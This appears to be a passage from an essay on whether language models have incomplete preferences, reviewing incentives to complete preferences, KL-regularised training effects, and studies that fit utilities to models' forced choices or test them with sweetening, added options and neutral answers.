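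In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue more generally that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete them. Lederman's consumer, for example, has no settled rate of exchange between apples and oranges. We can think of her as a committee of two members, one for each of her moods, who must both agree to any trade. Tomorrow she will be offered one of two trades with equal probability, either four apples for two oranges or four oranges for two apples. One member would veto the first trade and the other would veto the second. But if they agree today to accept whichever trade comes, each member expects to gain 1. The consumer will then accept a trade tomorrow that she didn't previously prefer to keeping her fruit.

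Both members gain only if they judge the agreement by its expected utility. An agent that satisfies Negative Dominance does not prefer the agreement, because it prefers neither of the possible trades to what it has. So the assumption that Thornley and colleagues use to extend POST to lotteries also removes this incentive for the agent to complete its preferences.

Thornley avoids the pump in another way. He proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads an agent to maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Such an agent ranks any two lotteries that give positive probability to the same lengths, so the holidaymaker's pump doesn't work on it when it chooses between such lotteries. He argues that competent agents only ever face choices of this kind. If he is right, a POST agent never has to choose in practice between options with a preference gap between them.

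## What do the choices of language models reveal about their preferences?

Cullen and colleagues trained their language models to choose at random between trajectory lengths, so they knew what pattern of choices to look for. Most language models have had no such training. To find out what these models prefer, researchers usually make them choose between two options many times and fit a ranking to the answers. Unless stated otherwise, we count a majority of choices as a preference, as most of these studies do. The answers often fit one ranking well, but the usual method ranks every option even if the model has preference gaps.

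### From tokens to outcomes

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws the next token from a softmax over these scores. The user or developer can often control some of the randomness by setting the temperature. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats the logits as fixed utilities and the temperature as the scale of Gumbel noise. This description is exact for choices between tokens, which are not themselves outcomes.

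Suppose a model has to answer "A" or "B" when choosing between the coast and the mountains. At a temperature of 1, its log-odds favour the coast by 1, but they also favour the letter A by 3, whatever A stands for. The model then chooses the coast 98% of the time when it is option A but only 12% of the time when it is option B, which averages to 55%. Removing the letter bias from the log-odds before calculating a probability gives 73% instead. At a temperature of 0.1, the model almost always answers "A", so the average is 50% and the coast and the mountains seem to be tied.

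Free answers raise another problem, because a model can express the same choice in many ways. Suppose it has three ways to begin an answer in favour of the coast, each with a probability of 20%, and one way to begin an answer in favour of the mountains, with a probability of 40%. It then chooses the coast 60% of the time. If the user lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5, the coast's share falls to 43%, and near zero the model almost always chooses the mountains. Changing the temperature can therefore reverse the model's majority preference, which it never did for the delivery robot.

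### How training can reverse a reward ranking

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while charging it for departing from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the reference model gives answer y, r(y) the reward for that answer, and β a positive number that sets the size of the charge. The best policy π maximizes

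Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the trained model to the reference model. Moving a tiny amount of probability to answer y changes this objective at the rate r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. As with the entropy bonus, these rates must be equal for all answers at the optimum, so

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Σ π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β),

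where the sum runs over all answers z.

Suppose the reference model gives a common answer 90% of the time and a rare answer 10% of the time, and the rare answer earns 1 more in reward. After training, the odds of the rare answer against the common one are exp(1/β)/9.

| Coefficient β | Probability of the common answer | Probability of the rare answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.455 | 50% | 50% |
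| 0.25 | 14% | 86% |

At a coefficient of 1, the model usually gives the answer with the lower reward, so choice frequencies can reverse the reward ranking even if training has worked perfectly. Lowering the sampling temperature afterwards strengthens this reversal. At a temperature near zero, the model always gives the common answer, so even the certainty reading implies that it prefers the answer with the lower reward.

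The model's choices agree with the full objective. At a coefficient of 1, always giving the common answer scores −0.105 and always giving the rare one scores −1.303, because the penalty outweighs the extra reward. Whether the model prefers the rare answer depends on whether we count the penalty as part of its preferences or as a constraint on them.

An observer could recover the reward ranking by comparing the model's answer probabilities before and after training, but not from the trained model's choices alone. Training made the rare answer 2.32 times as likely and the common answer 0.853 times as likely. The ratio of these factors is about 2.72, and its logarithm times β gives the rare answer's reward advantage of 1. This calculation assumes that training reached the optimum.

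### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The best-known study of this kind is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments, they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they averaged the answers over both orders of the options.

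They then fitted a random utility model with normally distributed noise. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 1, the model chooses x 76% of the time.

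Mazeika and colleagues report three changes as models become more capable, measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The models' choices become more decisive, with probabilities further from one half. Preference cycles become rarer, falling below 1% of the sampled trios in the largest models, whereas a model that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of trios. The fitted utilities also become better at predicting which of two outcomes a model chooses more often.

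The utilities were fairly stable. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, they remained strongly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, rephrased them, changed the punctuation or replaced the letters A and B with other labels. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and four subjects: religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

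These results are good evidence that the models don't choose arbitrarily, but much weaker evidence that their preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but a model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences by their definition and the lowest possible decisiveness score. They concede that decisive choices could be "merely random arrangements", which is why they also test for cycles and fit utilities.

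### What forced choices and fitted utilities assume

A forced choice turns every kind of indecision into an answer. The models of human choice that McElfresh and colleagues fitted to their kidney experiments show how much the way this happens can affect the choices we observe. Suppose a person would choose patient X 40% of the time and patient Y 10% of the time, and would otherwise prefer not to decide. If she has to name a patient, she might toss a coin whenever she is undecided, and would then name X 65% of the time. Or she might reconsider until she favours one of them, and would then name X 80% of the time. If we inferred a preference only from choice rates above 70%, we would say she prefers X in the second case but not in the first, although she was undecided equally often in both.

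Like any utility function, the fitted utilities assume complete preferences, and high accuracy doesn't justify this assumption. In the version of the two-lengths example where the agent chooses long trajectories 60% of the time, a fitted utility function would predict the more frequent choice in every pair and score 100%, even though, on the certainty reading, the agent has no preference between lengths.

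The low rate of cycles is more informative. Suppose an observer draws a preference for each pair from the choice probabilities, and the agent chooses between different lengths with even odds. The trio s1, l1 and l2 then produces a cycle a quarter of the time. If Mazeika and colleagues' rate of less than 1% came from draws like these, fewer than 4% of the trios could have been of this kind. So the largest models rarely choose at random among these outcomes. But many of the outcomes are very far apart, such as receiving $10 and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and we wouldn't expect even an agent with many preference gaps to have one between such outcomes. A model might also have a gap but always resolve it the same way, which would produce no cycles.

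Mazeika and colleagues also trained simple linear models to predict the fitted utilities from the language models' internal activations. The predictions were more accurate for larger language models, which suggests that these models represent something like the value of an outcome. But the linear models could not have detected a preference gap either, because the researchers trained them to produce a single average utility for each outcome.

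### Cycles that one noisy ranking cannot explain

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, dispute that one ranking with noise is enough to predict a model's choices. They tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities had more people, which of two isotopes had the longer half-life, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings.

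Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, which any single ranking with independent and identically distributed noise must satisfy. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the shortfall was larger than such noise could explain. For example, when gpt-oss-20b chose whom to sacrifice, it mostly picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Intransitivity remained significant when they compared only answers to the same wording in the same order, so the result does not depend on mixing prompts.

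This doesn't quite refute *Utility Engineering*, because Chawla and colleagues call only models with identically distributed noise "random utility models", while Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes. For example, if an agent's utilities for x, y and z average 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, it chooses x over y 92% of the time but x over z only 65%. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, but the agent's majority preferences still follow a single set of average utilities. Only cycles in majority preferences, like the one about the athlete, contradict the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

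Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model draws one of several rankings for each choice and applies it with softmax noise, or sometimes picks at random. They fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and tested them on pairs they had left out. The mixtures usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest improvements for half-lives and the moral dilemmas. The number of rankings needed varied widely. On the moral dilemmas, it was nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B and one for Gemma 4 31B. One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 combinations, which leaves the significant intransitivity in those cases unexplained.

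If a model actually uses several rankings, we can ask which preferences they share, as we did with the unanimity relation. But disagreement between the rankings isn't necessarily a preference gap. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its most common one. This is confusion about a fact, so it doesn't show that the model lacks a preference between cities. The moral dilemmas are a better place to look for gaps, but confusion could produce the same statistical pattern there too.

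Chawla and colleagues claim only that a model behaves as if it used the rankings, which may not exist inside it. They also acknowledge that they can't distinguish several rankings from noise that is correlated across options. Their results are therefore evidence against a single ranking with simple noise, but they don't show that the model's preferences are incomplete.

### Improving one option

The sweetening test is a more direct way to detect gaps, and Mazeika and colleagues give an example that comes close to one. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it always picked whichever was labeled option A. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. They conclude that GPT-4o always picks A when it is indifferent but has to choose. Treating such answers as even odds also made the fitted utilities more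 accurate across many models.

The example fits a preference gap just as well. An indifferent model should take the money if we add even $100 to the $3,000. If it still always picks A at $3,100 and $4,000, it may have a gap that $10,000 is enough to overcome. Or it may have a complete ranking and a bias towards the letter A. In the holiday example, at a temperature near zero, a bias of 3 outweighs any smaller difference in value, so the model would keep picking A as the other option improves within a range. With an open-weight model, we could check whether each improvement shifts the log-odds even when the answer stays the same.

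Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models choose better versions of an outcome at least as often as worse ones. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each by varying one property. They checked the order of the versions with another language model and kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They then asked models to choose between every step and each of the same 30 alternatives, repeating each question 20 times at a temperature of zero and switching the order of the options for half of the repetitions. A model passed for a given ladder and alternative if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

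| Model | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest did worse than the middle-sized one, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply emerge as models become more capable, and that earlier work overstated it.

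The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. It also doesn't measure preference gaps. Suppose a model has a gap between an alternative and every step of a ladder, and always picks the option labeled A. It chooses each step exactly half the time and passes. A second model with the same preferences tosses a fair coin for every answer. Random dips are almost unavoidable in seven sets of 20 tosses, so it passes only about 0.2% of the time, even though it differs from the first model only in how it resolves the gap. A temperature of zero removes most of this randomness, so the failures probably have little to do with coin tossing and more likely reflect unstable or intransitive judgments.

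To find a preference gap, we would look for a series of options where the model reliably prefers each option to the one before it, but remains undecided between several of them and the same alternative. Ajayi and colleagues collected both kinds of comparison, so a similar design could test for gaps if it also distinguished them from a bias towards one answer letter.

### Adding an option

Position bias is strong even in some recent models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes how twelve models, tested in June 2026, chose between investments. When both options were the same investment, nine of the models put an average of more than 95% of their probability on one label. But once the researchers corrected for position, all twelve favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk over one that was worse on both counts.

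The same study tested whether adding a third investment, worse than both of the others, changed the odds between the original two. Its index is 1 if the odds stay the same. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with 0.920, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2. Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.122, which corresponds to a factor of about 15. The study concludes that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, so choice probabilities should be used cautiously as measures of a stable strength of preference.

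These violations don't indicate preference gaps. Adding a third investment that is worse than the other two shouldn't affect a model's choice between them, whether it is indifferent or has a gap. Adding an improved version of only one investment would be more informative, as it was in the two-lengths example.

The study also reports a "completeness" score, which measures how much probability a model puts on the permitted labels. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.758 because about a quarter of its probability went to other tokens, which may reflect how the model formats its answers. A model could score 1 and still have preference gaps between most of the investments.

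### Letting a model decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 language models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of choosing. They asked the models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. In the abstract comparisons, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. A forced-choice test would have recorded all of these as preferences.

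They then tested whether the ranking of values from the abstract questions matched the ranking from forced choices in the dilemmas. The match improved when they let models give neutral answers to the abstract questions and left those answers out of the ranking. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about zero for unrelated ones) rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests many of the forced answers to the abstract questions were close to arbitrary. When the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlations fell to around zero or below, because many models gave too few decisive answers to produce a meaningful ranking.

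Of these studies, this one bears most directly on preference gaps, but the share of neutral answers doesn't measure how many gaps a model has. "Equal Preference" literally describes a tie rather than a gap. Even someone with complete preferences could sensibly answer "Depends" to an abstract question, because whether truthfulness matters more than privacy may depend on what is at stake. This explanation is less convincing for the detailed dilemmas, where some Mistral models still gave neutral answers almost every time. But developers may have trained their models to avoid taking sides on moral questions.

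A model that rarely declines to choose might still have preference gaps. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on selection problems where they could answer "none of the above". When no valid solution existed, GPT-5.2 gave this answer 61% of the time and a Claude 4.5 model 3% of the time. This shows that some models pick an option even when they should decline, although the problems tested reasoning about preferences, not the models' own preferences.

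Combining neutral answers with the sweetening test would separate ties from gaps better than either does alone. If a model calls two fully described outcomes equal, an experimenter can improve one slightly and ask again. If the model still declines to choose between the two, but reliably prefers the improved outcome to its original version, its answers fit a preference gap. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with different wordings and option orders to rule out a habit of giving neutral answers.
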